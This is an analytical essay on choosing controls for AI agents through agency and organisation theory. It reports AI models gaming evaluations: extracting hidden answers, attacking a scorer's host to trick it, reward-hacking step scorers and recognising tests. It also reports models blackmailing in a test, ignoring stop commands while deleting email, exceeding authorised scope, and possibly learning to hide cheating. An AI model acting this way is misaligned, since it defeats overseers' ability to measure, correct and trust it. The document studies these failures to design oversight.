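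METR counted an attempt as cheating if Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
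|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having noticed the cheating.

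METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate may be different elsewhere. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. AI agents can also investigate the systems that score them. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining in was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

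### Results that arrive too late

Even an accurate measurement may not help if it arrives after the damage. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists timely intervention as a component of effective oversight, along with knowledge of the system, observation of its actions and control over its behaviour. People have to be able to act before small divergences become serious failures.

Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 claims a month, and a new version of the model raises wrong refusals from 1 to 5 per cent of claims. An audit at the end of the month would find the problem after about 400 additional customers had lost out. If an employee instead made a fresh decision on 50 randomly chosen claims each day, she would normally find two or three wrong refusals in five days. With the new version she would find about twelve, enough to signal a problem. By then, about 67 additional claims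 would have been wrongly refused.

Other results can't be measured sooner, however much is spent. A company that uses an AI model to choose among job applicants may need two years to find out which of them work well, and by then it will probably be using another model. The company can still use the results to judge whether it was right to trust the old model, but not to decide how to adjust the new one. Ouchi's research laboratory also has to wait for its results, but it still employs the scientist when the discovery proves its worth.

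Sometimes a principal sees a bad result as it happens and still can't stop it. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete but take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting until she shut the program down by hand.

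### What correction requires

The retailer can correct a wrong refusal by paying the customer, but stopping the AI agent from refusing such claims is harder. Like the superior of Ouchi's dress buyer, a retailer with a high monthly error rate may not know what to change.

The retailer may not be able to make a proper diagnosis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should establish, after serious misbehaviour by an AI agent, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would also require deep access, which a company that only rents the model doesn't have. The retailer can rewrite its instructions, restrict the agent or choose another model,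 but it may have to do so without knowing the cause.

A developer that can retrain the model can penalise the cheating it detects, but this may only teach the model to hide its cheating. Penalties for bad reasons in a chain of thought carry the same risk. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, because people would then probably notice worse tendencies too. It says it could become more worried about future models that showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

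Some harms, such as the loss of an Apollo crew, can't be corrected, and a company may cause more damage than it can pay for. Before using an AI system that could cause such harm, a company has to know that the harm is sufficiently unlikely.

### Failures too rare to test for

A clean test supports a limit on the failure rate, and the limit depends on the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance at 5 per cent and take logarithms:

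(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n test cases without a failure, statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were higher, n cases in a row would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. The manager who tested 300 claims and planned for an error rate of up to 1 per cent was using this rule, since 3/300 is 1 per cent.

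For rare failures the numbers soon become unmanageable. To show that an AI agent wrongly closes no more than 1 account in 100,000, the retailer needs

n ≈ 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

trials without a single failure. That is thirty months of its claims. If an employee took five minutes to check each one, the work would take 25,000 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time employment. If one failure turned up, the retailer would need about 474,000 trials, with no second failure, to support the same limit. Software can check some outcomes far more cheaply, such as whether an account is still open, but not whether the agent was right to close it.

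The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the trials are independent. Neither assumption holds if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose all 300,000 practice claims come from one simulator, which gives its invented customers slightly odd names. If the model can recognise the simulation from the names, it can do so in every trial. The results then share a common cause, so together they are closer to one observation, that the model behaves well in this simulator, than to 300,000 separate ones.

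The effect is easy to work out if the model detects only some of the tests. Let d be the share it detects, and suppose it never fails in those. Only the remaining (1 − d)·n trials say anything about real use, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − d)·n)

If the model detects 90 per cent of the tests, 300,000 clean trials support a limit of only 1 in 10,000. If it detects all of them, no number of clean trials supports any limit. The retailer usually won't know what share of the tests the model detects.

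METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. In Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail scenario, Claude had 180 clean runs, so the rule would put the upper limit on its blackmail rate at 3/180, or 1.7 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, the rate was 7 per cent. The suppression may have changed the model in other ways, so its rate in a real office could be higher or lower than that. But the 180 clean runs gave less assurance than the 1.7 per cent limit suggests.

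### Rewarding the steps

If final results are an unreliable guide, a developer might instead reward the steps that lead to them. AI researchers call this process supervision, and call rewarding final results outcome supervision. The steps are often lines in a model's chain of thought, which may not reflect its internal processing, so process supervision is a form of behaviour control that covers only the text.

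Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two methods on school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate people's worked solutions. They gave wrong final answers almost equally often, in 23.5 and 22.3 per cent of problems. But 19.8 per cent of the first model's correct answers had a wrong step in the working, compared with 11.4 per cent of the second's. The people who judged the steps often disagreed, so these last two figures are rough. In one solution, a model calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the right answer.

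Uesato and colleagues also trained separate models to score solutions. A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. By combining worked examples with a scorer of this kind, they reduced wrong final answers to 12.7 per cent and wrong steps among correct answers to 3.4 per cent. They warned that mathematics may be a favourable case, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers there. In customer service, by contrast, manipulating people may be an effective way to raise their reported satisfaction.

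They advise rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and rewarding steps elsewhere. They add, as Ouchi might have, that people can judge steps only if they understand the task. For example, anyone can measure a new computer chip's power use, but it takes an expert to judge the decisions in its layout.

They also give a safety reason for rewarding steps. An AI agent scored on total customer satisfaction could raise its score by changing what customers want or by interfering with the scoring. If someone judges each action by itself and later events don't affect that judgement, the agent gains nothing from either tactic. This protection depends on the judge recognising harmful actions before their effects appear.

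The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a much stronger result for process supervision. The OpenAI team used harder mathematics problems and trained a scorer on about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps. For each of 500 test problems, the scorer looked at many solutions written by another model and picked the one it rated highest. Its pick was correct 78.2 per cent of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was correct 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for a scorer trained on final answers.

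The two large scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where the solutions were the same. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to more precise feedback, because judging the steps locates the error, which a wrong final answer does not. The experiments used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a model, so they could not show whether a model would learn to exploit a step scorer.

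### The return to final answers

The reasoning models that followed from 2025 still learned largely from checked final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how the first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason.

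DeepSeek avoided trained scorers for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them also takes a lot of computation. With a simple program that only compares an answer with the known correct one, eloquent reasoning doesn't affect the score. DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas about good reasoning might prevent a model from finding better ways to reason.

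*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tried step scorers early on but gave them up, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. In Ouchi's terms, nobody knew the transformation process well enough, but the answers were easy to measure, so DeepSeek chose outcome control for the same reason as the fashion boutique.

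Under this method, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek rewarded the next version for keeping to one language, which improved readability but slightly reduced performance. For general requests, which have no answer to check, DeepSeek used trained scorers after all. It used the ones that judged people's preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A program can't check the refund agent's decisions either, unless employees have already decided the same cases.

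Other work gives mixed support for returning to supervising the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps). This suggests that outcome supervision has no fundamental disadvantage, but those factors can be large in practice. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, for instance, learning from outcomes could require 10,000 times as much data for a task with 100 steps.

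*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many ways of rewarding steps, with three sizes of model and two sets of problems, and found none that worked. Even a plausible reward was highly specific to its task, so one for algebra would not suit logic. This is again a problem of programmability, because someone has to work out the right steps for each kind of task.

More promising methods make the reward for a step depend on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes one for programming that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program runs successfully. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties the reward for each step to both the steps before it and the final answer. It reports that this resists reward hacking better than earlier step scorers, though that claim comes from the method's inventors. *Deep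 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that mixed rewards are difficult to calibrate and that their signals may conflict. The retailer would have to decide, for example, how many points a correct refusal should lose because the AI agent never opened the photograph.

### Sound steps that lead nowhere

Rewards for steps can fail in the opposite way, when the steps look right but don't produce good results. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics, using only scores from publicly available step scorers. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4 per cent of the answers were correct. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43 per cent of the rise to style. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because the problems were very hard for such a small model. It is worrying that the scores became nearly perfect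 without a matching improvement in the answers.

The model learned to exploit different scorers in different ways. With one, it wrote elaborate but wrong reasoning. With another, it wrote very little, because text with almost no content contains almost no errors. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these scorers detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. Larger scorers may be harder to fool, as one they examined resisted a more direct attack that fooled a smaller scorer of the same family.

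Human judges can run into a similar problem even when they aren't fooled. In the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' project, people judged several possible next steps at each point, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of steps that were reasonable and correct but made hardly any progress. The team later had the model write whole solutions first, and people judged each one only as far as its first bad step.

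A refund agent rewarded for its steps could get stuck in the same way. It might ask the customer for a photograph of the kettle, then a clearer one, then proof of purchase, then a picture of the packaging. The policy permits each request, so someone checking the log would find no mistake. After three weeks the customer would still have neither a refund nor a refusal she could appeal.

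## Choosing controls for an AI system that cannot be fully inspected

Rewarding a model for results can teach it to cheat, and rewarding it for following steps can leave a customer sending photographs of a kettle for three weeks. A retailer therefore has to choose its controls carefully and will usually need several. Ouchi and Eisenhardt offer a method for choosing, but they were writing about managing people, and some of their assumptions fail for an AI agent.

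### Which assumptions of agency theory survive

Eisenhardt's principal deals with an agent who has her own goals, knows things the principal doesn't, and dislikes effort and risk. The difference in goals also applies to an AI agent, because training and instructions may lead it to pursue something the retailer doesn't want. The difference in information applies too. Dislike of effort mostly doesn't apply, although training can favour short cuts that look much like shirking. Dislike of risk doesn't apply at all, because an AI agent has no income to lose.

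One of Eisenhardt's arguments against outcome control does not apply to an AI agent. Commission exposed the shop assistant to bad luck, so the owner had to pay her more to accept it. An AI agent needs no such payment, but the retailer still bears the risk. If R is the retailer's aversion to risk and s is the variance of its monthly profit, the risk costs the retailer R·s/2, by the same reasoning as in the shop assistant model. The formula contains no commission rate because the retailer has no agent to share the risk with. The retailer can reduce this cost only by making its profit less variable, for example by capping refunds, or by passing some of the risk to another company.

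The developer is the obvious candidate to bear the risk. A contract could make it pay for each wrong refusal, or let it charge only for claims that its model decides correctly. Eisenhardt's argument then applies to the developer, which will ask a higher price for accepting the risk. Even with a thousand customers, the developer will find this risk harder to spread because the model's mistakes affect them all, so their losses tend to come together.

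Ouchi's argument about Apollo still holds, because it concerned a principal who could not accept a failure. For ordinary work, the cost of measurement now matters most. If an experienced employee needs five minutes to decide a claim again, rechecking all 10,000 claims a month takes about 833 hours and costs roughly 20,800 euros at 25 euros an hour. Rechecking 50 a day costs about 3,100 euros a month. Software can compare the logged steps of every claim with the policy at very little cost.

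The retailer can also save on checking by letting the AI agent do more without approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this raises the residual loss, the cost of delegation that remains after all precautions. An agent that may pay up to 200 euros without approval needs fewer reviews than one with a 50-euro limit, but a single mistaken payment can cost four times as much.

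Legal scholars and computer scientists disagree about how much the rest of the theory helps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that a model's training objective resembles an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down everything that matters. A contract with a removal man doesn't mention the vase in the hallway, but he walks around it because law and custom fill the gaps. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need some way of filling gaps as people do. Today's language models have learned many such norms from human writing, so the larger difficulty now is that they don't always apply them.

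Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the economics and law of agency and argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may delegate to other agents.

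Kolt's doubts apply to some controls more than others. The AI agent works too fast for an employee to read every claim, but payment software can still check a limit. It is hard to learn why the agent refused a claim because its processing can't be interpreted, but the retailer can still see that it never opened the order. Kolt is right that enforcement against the agent is mostly ineffective, though the retailer may have a legal claim against its developer.

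Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are more hopeful about borrowing from organisation theory, but they warn against copying human organisations outright. An AI agent's incentives are set by a reward function rather than a contract, and it doesn't keep to its assigned role very consistently over long exchanges. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that an AI agent can also change after the principal has delegated the work. This weakens Eisenhardt's proposition that long relationships favour behaviour control because the principal learns how to judge the agent. When a developer replaces a model, much of what the retailer has learned about the old one may no longer apply.

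### Four tasks in Ouchi's table

Ouchi's two conditions, knowing the right steps and being able to measure the result, still distinguish kinds of AI work. Each of these four tasks belongs in a different cell of his table.

| Task | Steps known? | Result easy to measure? | Main control | What to log or measure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund claims under fixed rules | Yes | No | Behaviour control | Order opened, clause applied, evidence requested, amount paid | Software checks every claim; an employee decides a sample again |
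| Advertising copy | No | Yes | Outcome control | Sales per visitor, minus returns | An analyst who didn't commission the copy |
| Database migration | Yes | Yes | Either; both where failure is costly | Every command; records and balances before and after | Test software the AI agent can't change; a database engineer |
| Open-ended research | No | No | Selection of the model and expert judgement | Sources, code, and all experiments, including failed ones | Researchers outside the project |

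Behaviour control suits refunds because the retailer wrote the procedure and wrong refusals are expensive to detect. The fit is imperfect because no rule specifies exactly when a blurred photograph shows a crack. For that part of the work, the retailer has to pay for the more expensive check on a sample of claims.

Behaviour control also requires the retailer to know what its own rules are. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term "rule debt" for the result of moving decision rules out of properly managed software and into an AI agent's instructions. Suppose that in February an employee instructs the agent to refuse claims with photographs taken outdoors, because of a fraud that month. By August the fraud has stopped and the employee has left, but the instruction is still there. Nobody is responsible for it or has tested it, and it contradicts the published policy.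 An auditor who compared the agent's steps with its instructions would find nothing wrong.

Advertising copy is the modern equivalent of Ouchi's dress buyer. Nobody can list the steps that lead to a successful advertisement, but the retailer can show the old text to half its visitors and the new text to the other half, at random, and count the sales. Even this takes longer than it sounds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d in the share of visitors who buy, a common approximation for the number needed in each group is

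n ≈ 16·p·(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average share who buy. If the old text sells to 2 per cent of visitors and the new one to 2.4 per cent, then p is 0.022, d is 0.004 and n is about 21,500. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need 43 days to test one advertisement. A large shop can therefore use outcome control where a small one can't, although the task is the same.

Sales figures also don't measure whether the advertisement is true. A false claim that a kettle boils water in ten seconds might sell many kettles. Subtracting returns from sales helps a little, but customers return kettles only after they have been misled, so someone who knows the product should check the factual claims before publication.

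In the database migration, the retailer asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new system. Engineers know the steps, which are to back up the data, rehearse on a copy, move the records, compare the two systems and switch over. They can also test the result, because the number of records and the total store credit should not change. Ouchi expected an organisation with both options to choose the cheaper one unless a failure would be unacceptable. A failure during the rehearsal wastes only some computing time, so the engineers can let the agent choose its own steps and test the result. A failure on the live system could erase customers' credit, so software should block deletions there and an engineer should approve the switch. The agent must not be able to edit the tests, since altering a test may be easier than moving the data correctly.

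Research remains the hardest case. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to look for new battery materials. The company can check that the papers the agent cites exist, that its code reproduces its figures and that its report includes the experiments that failed. These checks don't show whether the line of research is worth pursuing. Xian and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent at intermediate points in long tasks, much as employers supervise new staff closely at first and later judge them by what they deliver. This helps where a project has milestones, such as a material that survives a hundred charging cycles. Otherwise the company depends on experienced scientists to judge the work, and on having chosen a model whose earlier work those scientists have examined.

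Somebody has to answer for each of these tasks, though not necessarily whoever runs the software. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that accountability tends to stay with an organisation when its outputs take a lot of work to verify or when it can't transfer responsibility for them. A law firm might buy software that extracts dates from contracts, because a clerk can check a date in seconds, but still sign its legal advice itself. The theory is new, and its illustrations don't test it. For refunds, it implies that the retailer can rent a tool for reading photographs but can't pass on its duty to answer the customer.

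### Putting limits around an opaque system

A factory doesn't need to understand everything a robot arm might do if nobody can walk within its reach. Engineers call the space the arm can reach the work envelope. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the idea to AI, and Scott Robbins set out five ways to put such an envelope around an opaque system. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) used Robbins's list to study the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees that keeps a register of some 809,000 companies.

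| Limit | What it restricts | At the Danish Business Authority | For a refund agent on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The setting and the cases the system handles | A filter removed images that weren't documents | Customers can send any text or picture, so something must interpret it first |
| Training data | The examples it learns from | Staff controlled the data and the timing of retraining | The developer has already chosen most of the data |
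| Input | The sources and quality of data it receives in use | Software rotated badly angled photographs of identity documents | The retailer can restrict which records it opens, but not what customers write |
| Output | The results or actions it can produce | Models gave probabilities, and case workers decided | Software can cap payments and withhold tools, but messages are free text |
| Function | The purposes for which people may use it | The law had already fixed the purposes | The same model could also profile customers, unless the retailer prevents it |

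The agency had eight machine-learning projects, several of which used models that its own data scientists couldn't explain. One of these models was a neural network that estimated whether a document founding a company had been signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document. The agency added a filter so that the network would receive only the kind of image it had been trained to handle, but didn't try to find out how the network had produced this result.

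The signature model also shows why an output limit can make an explanation unnecessary. If a company asked why the agency had rejected its document, a case worker could look at the page and say that it had no signature. She didn't need to know anything about the network, because its result was easy enough to measure that she could verify it in seconds. Another of the agency's models estimated the probability that a newly registered company would commit fraud, which nobody can verify by looking at a form. The data scientists passed harder cases like these to people who knew the field.

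The agency also decided that its models would not learn from new cases while in use. Fixed models go out of date, so staff retrained them periodically, and case workers helped judge when this was necessary. One case worker recalled a year in which many bakeries committed fraud. Other departments wanted a model that would find more cases exactly like the ones they knew, but by then the people behind such frauds had moved on to flowers and computers.

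For models that affected the public directly, a case worker always made the final decision. Staff could change the threshold at which a model raised a warning, or "mute" a model that had become useless. A member of the machine-learning team explained that in court the agency would legally have to present only the human's decision. This advantage is slightly worrying because it could make the case worker a moral crumple zone. Her power to mute the model makes this less likely, though the study doesn't report how often case workers disagreed with a model or how much time they had.

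Asatiani and colleagues conclude that such limits let an organisation use a wider range of models without excessive risk. Their evidence comes from interviews, documents and the diaries of one author, whose doctorate the agency partly funded. It shows convincingly how the agency worked, but it doesn't include error rates before and after. They also couldn't follow the long-term effects. They advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before putting limits around an opaque one, and Rudin would give the same advice.

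*Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), an earlier article on the same agency, argues that people can often explain a system's mistakes from its goals, training data, inputs, outputs or setting, without inspecting the model's internals. Its example from Australia also shows that even an explainable system can be as opaque as a neural network to staff and the people it affects. A simple system for finding welfare debts combined two incompatible sources of data and calculated the debts wrongly. Its method could have been explained, but nobody had told either group about the mismatch.

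Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, followed up this work in three other organisations. One system predicted who would fall behind with land tax, another looked for signs of sepsis in a hospital waiting room, and the third checked contractors' safety documents. In each case, data scientists and experienced staff had to explain their work to each other at length, and the staff knew less about their own tasks than everyone had assumed.

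At the hospital, the official procedure had nurses walking round the waiting room to look for changes in patients' condition, but the project team found that the nurses were too busy to do it. The nurses also relied on simple cut-offs, treating a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and a pulse of 119 as no sign. At the company that checked contractors, a blind test against an early version of the model showed that the expert who had written the criteria had applied them wrongly. This matters for behaviour control because an organisation that thinks it knows the right steps may only have a document that describes them. Before a retailer checks an AI agent against its refund procedure, it should find out whether its best employees follow that procedure.

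The tax agency's solution to opacity is less convincing. Its developers combined a neural network with a more readable model called a random forest, and showed staff which factors mattered most in the forest. This explains the forest's part of the combined prediction but not the neural network's. The study is based on 15 interviews with 11 people, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say its findings apply mainly to organisations with some influence over how their system is developed. A company that buys access to a chatbot from a large developer may have almost no such influence.

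### What limits cannot do for a general-purpose model

The Danish signature model performed one task and could give only three answers. A general-purpose model is worth buying because it can handle cases nobody listed in advance, and every limit that makes it more predictable also removes some of that ability. For example, the retailer would hardly need a language model if it accepted only claims made by ticking boxes.

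A boundary is also harder to enforce when the input is language. The retailer could use a second model to block messages that have nothing to do with refunds, but that model might misclassify messages too. A customer could also write a relevant complaint and add a sentence telling the AI agent to approve the refund, which a filter for image quality would not catch.

Output limits are the most dependable control for such a model, but they have gaps too. An agent that can't issue a refund above 50 euros might still promise one in a message, and the customer would reasonably expect the retailer to honour it. A limit also holds only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces it. Since the attack on Hugging Face, that is no longer safe to assume for the most capable models.

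The cost of monitoring an agent rises with the range of actions it can take. Xian and colleagues rate this cost as low for a tool that turns text into table entries, moderate for an airline's customer-service agent, and high for a general-purpose agent with a very large range of actions. Specialised agents, however, cost more to adapt when the work changes. The retailer might accept that cost for refunds because the policy changes perhaps twice a year.

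### Training a model in values

No limit or rule covers every claim, so the retailer also depends on how the model tends to behave where its instructions don't apply. Developers try to shape these tendencies by training the model on examples of good answers and training it to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. They sometimes also use written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions.

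This resembles the long training behind Ouchi's clan control. Nobody can list every lie, so a developer trains a model to be honest. Clan control also depends on selection, and though the retailer can't train a model in its own traditions, it can choose among models as an employer chooses among applicants. It could give three models the same 300 claims and an instruction to refuse those from customers who seem unlikely to complain, then see which models object.

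Such objections can protect an employer from its own bad instructions. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many people refused instructions to cheat that the models usually obeyed. Training a model in values is an attempt to keep that protection when software does the work.

The comparison with a clan is weaker on membership. A clan's members stay for years, watch one another and lose something if their colleagues stop trusting them. A model has no career to protect, and its developer can replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently. The retailer's evidence about the old version's character may not apply to the new one.

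Shared values are also harder to verify in a model than in a person. A scientist in Ouchi's laboratory who only displayed the right attitudes would have to keep up the act for decades, on modest pay, in front of colleagues who see her when she is tired. Training a model strengthens the display itself, because raters see only the model's answers. A lasting tendency to treat customers fairly would earn the same scores as a habit of producing fair-sounding text wherever both lead to the same answers, so training can't select one over the other. Their answers would differ only in situations that the training didn't cover, and those are the ones for which the retailer wanted good values.

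Tests can fail for the same reason if the model recognises them, as Claude seems to have done in the blackmail scenario. The retailer also can't judge a model's character as it would a person's. We expect a clerk who is scrupulously honest with colleagues to be fairly honest with customers, but a model may behave well in English conversation and less well in Estonian or when calling tools.

Developers can run a model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which an employer cannot do with a scientist. They may therefore know more about how the model behaves in the situations they have thought to test than a laboratory director ever knows about how her staff behave. This makes training in values worth having as one control among several, but it doesn't justify removing the limit on payments.

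### Checking conduct at scale

Behaviour control needs someone or something to check the work, and AI can increase that work faster than an organisation can add reviewers. This problem arises in software teams, where a colleague normally reviews each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it takes effect. He et al. reported in July 2026 that pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times the baseline.

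Suppose ten developers used to submit five pull requests each per week, and the team spent half an hour reviewing each request, or 25 hours a week in total. With 2.09 times as many pull requests, it would need about 52 hours. If it still had only 25, the average time per review would fall from 30 minutes to just over 14. Nobody would have decided to lower the standard of checking, and every change would still have a person's approval on record.

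The number of pull requests can overstate the review work, since developers may have split their changes into smaller pieces that take less time to read. But reviewers also have to understand code they didn't write, and perhaps code that no person wrote. A team can let automated tests handle routine changes and keep its reviewers for the parts that could do the most damage, such as payments and access rights. It can also accept fewer changes, which is sometimes the right choice, though probably the least popular.

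A developer can also withhold a model before anyone else uses it. In September 2026, the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI based this decision on the model's conduct. It could decide that the model exceeded its permissions too often without knowing why it did so. The model might have passed a test of results alone, because an AI agent can finish a task very well by using a password without permission. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes the same distinction when it proposes measuring delegated work against the mandate as well as task success.

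The decision also shows how much a deployer depends on the developer. A retailer could discover the same tendency only by using the model and reading its logs, perhaps after the model had done some damage. It can't tell from the news report how often the model exceeded its scope or what rate OpenAI would have accepted. The word "reliably" implies a threshold, which the developer currently sets.

### Questions for choosing and combining controls

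A deployer can work through its choices in this order. Limits come before measurement because they can prevent harm, while measurement usually detects harm that has already happened. The answers are for the retailer with 10,000 claims a month.

1. Does the task need an opaque model? Only in part. Once the model has extracted the facts from the customer's message, a readable list of rules can decide the simple claims under 50 euros. Claims that require judgement go to the AI agent.

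2. Which harms could the retailer not afford or put right, and what would prevent them? The agent doesn't need to close accounts or change bank details, so the retailer withholds those tools. Payment software applies the 50-euro limit to each order as a whole, so that several small payments can't get around it.

3. Which steps does the retailer know to be right? The agent must open the correct order, apply the current clause and ask for evidence no more than twice. Software checks this for every claim. A named employee owns the agent's instructions, and nobody changes them without a dated record and a test.

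4. Which results can the retailer measure, how soon and at what cost? An experienced employee decides 50 random claims a day again, without seeing the agent's answer. At five minutes each, this takes a little over four hours. She also takes extra claims in Estonian. Software records how long each customer waits for a decision, since correct steps can still lead nowhere.

5. What remains for the model's own tendencies to settle? Mostly ambiguous photographs and upset customers. The retailer chooses the model partly by testing how it handles them, including whether an angry message changes the decision. Where the agent and the employee often disagree about a kind of claim, employees take over that kind.

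6. Can the people who check do so properly? The employee needs those four hours free of other work and the authority to reverse a decision. The head of customer service answers to the board for the controls and the error rate, and the developer answers for changes to the model. If the contract doesn't require notice of such changes, the retailer has to look for them itself.

7. What would make the retailer stop? It sets a threshold in advance, such as seven wrong refusals among the 250 claims checked in five days. If the true error rate is still 1 per cent, chance alone will produce seven or more in about 1.4 per cent of five-day periods, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the check will raise the alarm about 97 per cent of the time. Employees then decide all claims until the retailer has found a remedy or another model, and any new version goes through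 the same tests before it decides a single claim.

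## Legal duties of conduct and liability for results

A retailer that sets its own threshold for switching off an AI agent can also raise that threshold in a busy month. The law can remove some of this discretion. A regulator can tell the retailer in advance what to do. After harm occurs, a court can examine whether the retailer took enough care, or make it pay regardless of how careful it was.

### What a court has to find out

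Under negligence, someone who causes harm has to pay only if she took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, she has to pay even if she took every precaution. Negligence therefore works like behaviour control and strict liability like outcome control, except that the behaviour is the defendant's and not the AI agent's. Suppose a company's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. A court that applies negligence will ask how the company tested the robot, where it let the robot drive and what it did after earlier near misses. The court can answer these questions without knowing what the robot computed.

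Strict liability and negligence require different evidence. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm (and, in practice, who caused it). A court applying negligence must also determine how much care would have been best and how much the defendant took. A manager who uses behaviour control needs the same two kinds of knowledge.

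Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, takes an old example from the English jurist William Blackstone. A tavern servant sells a man bad wine, which makes him ill. The innkeeper has to pay because he gave the servant a general command to sell wine, even though he never told him to sell that wine to that man. Courts later extended the rule to wrongs that employees commit on purpose while acting within the scope of their work. The court examines what the servant did and whether it was part of his job, without expecting the innkeeper to have controlled the servant's mind.

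This rule doesn't apply neatly to software. It makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, and an AI agent can't commit a legal wrong because it has no legal duties. An employer can also be liable for its own negligence in hiring, training or supervising someone. That rule is easier to apply to software because it depends on the employer's own conduct.

The customer with the broken kettle probably wouldn't need any of these rules. She could rely on the contract of sale or on consumer law, which generally doesn't require her to show that the retailer was careless. Negligence and strict liability matter more when an AI system injures a stranger or does damage that no contract covers.

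### How each rule affects care and activity

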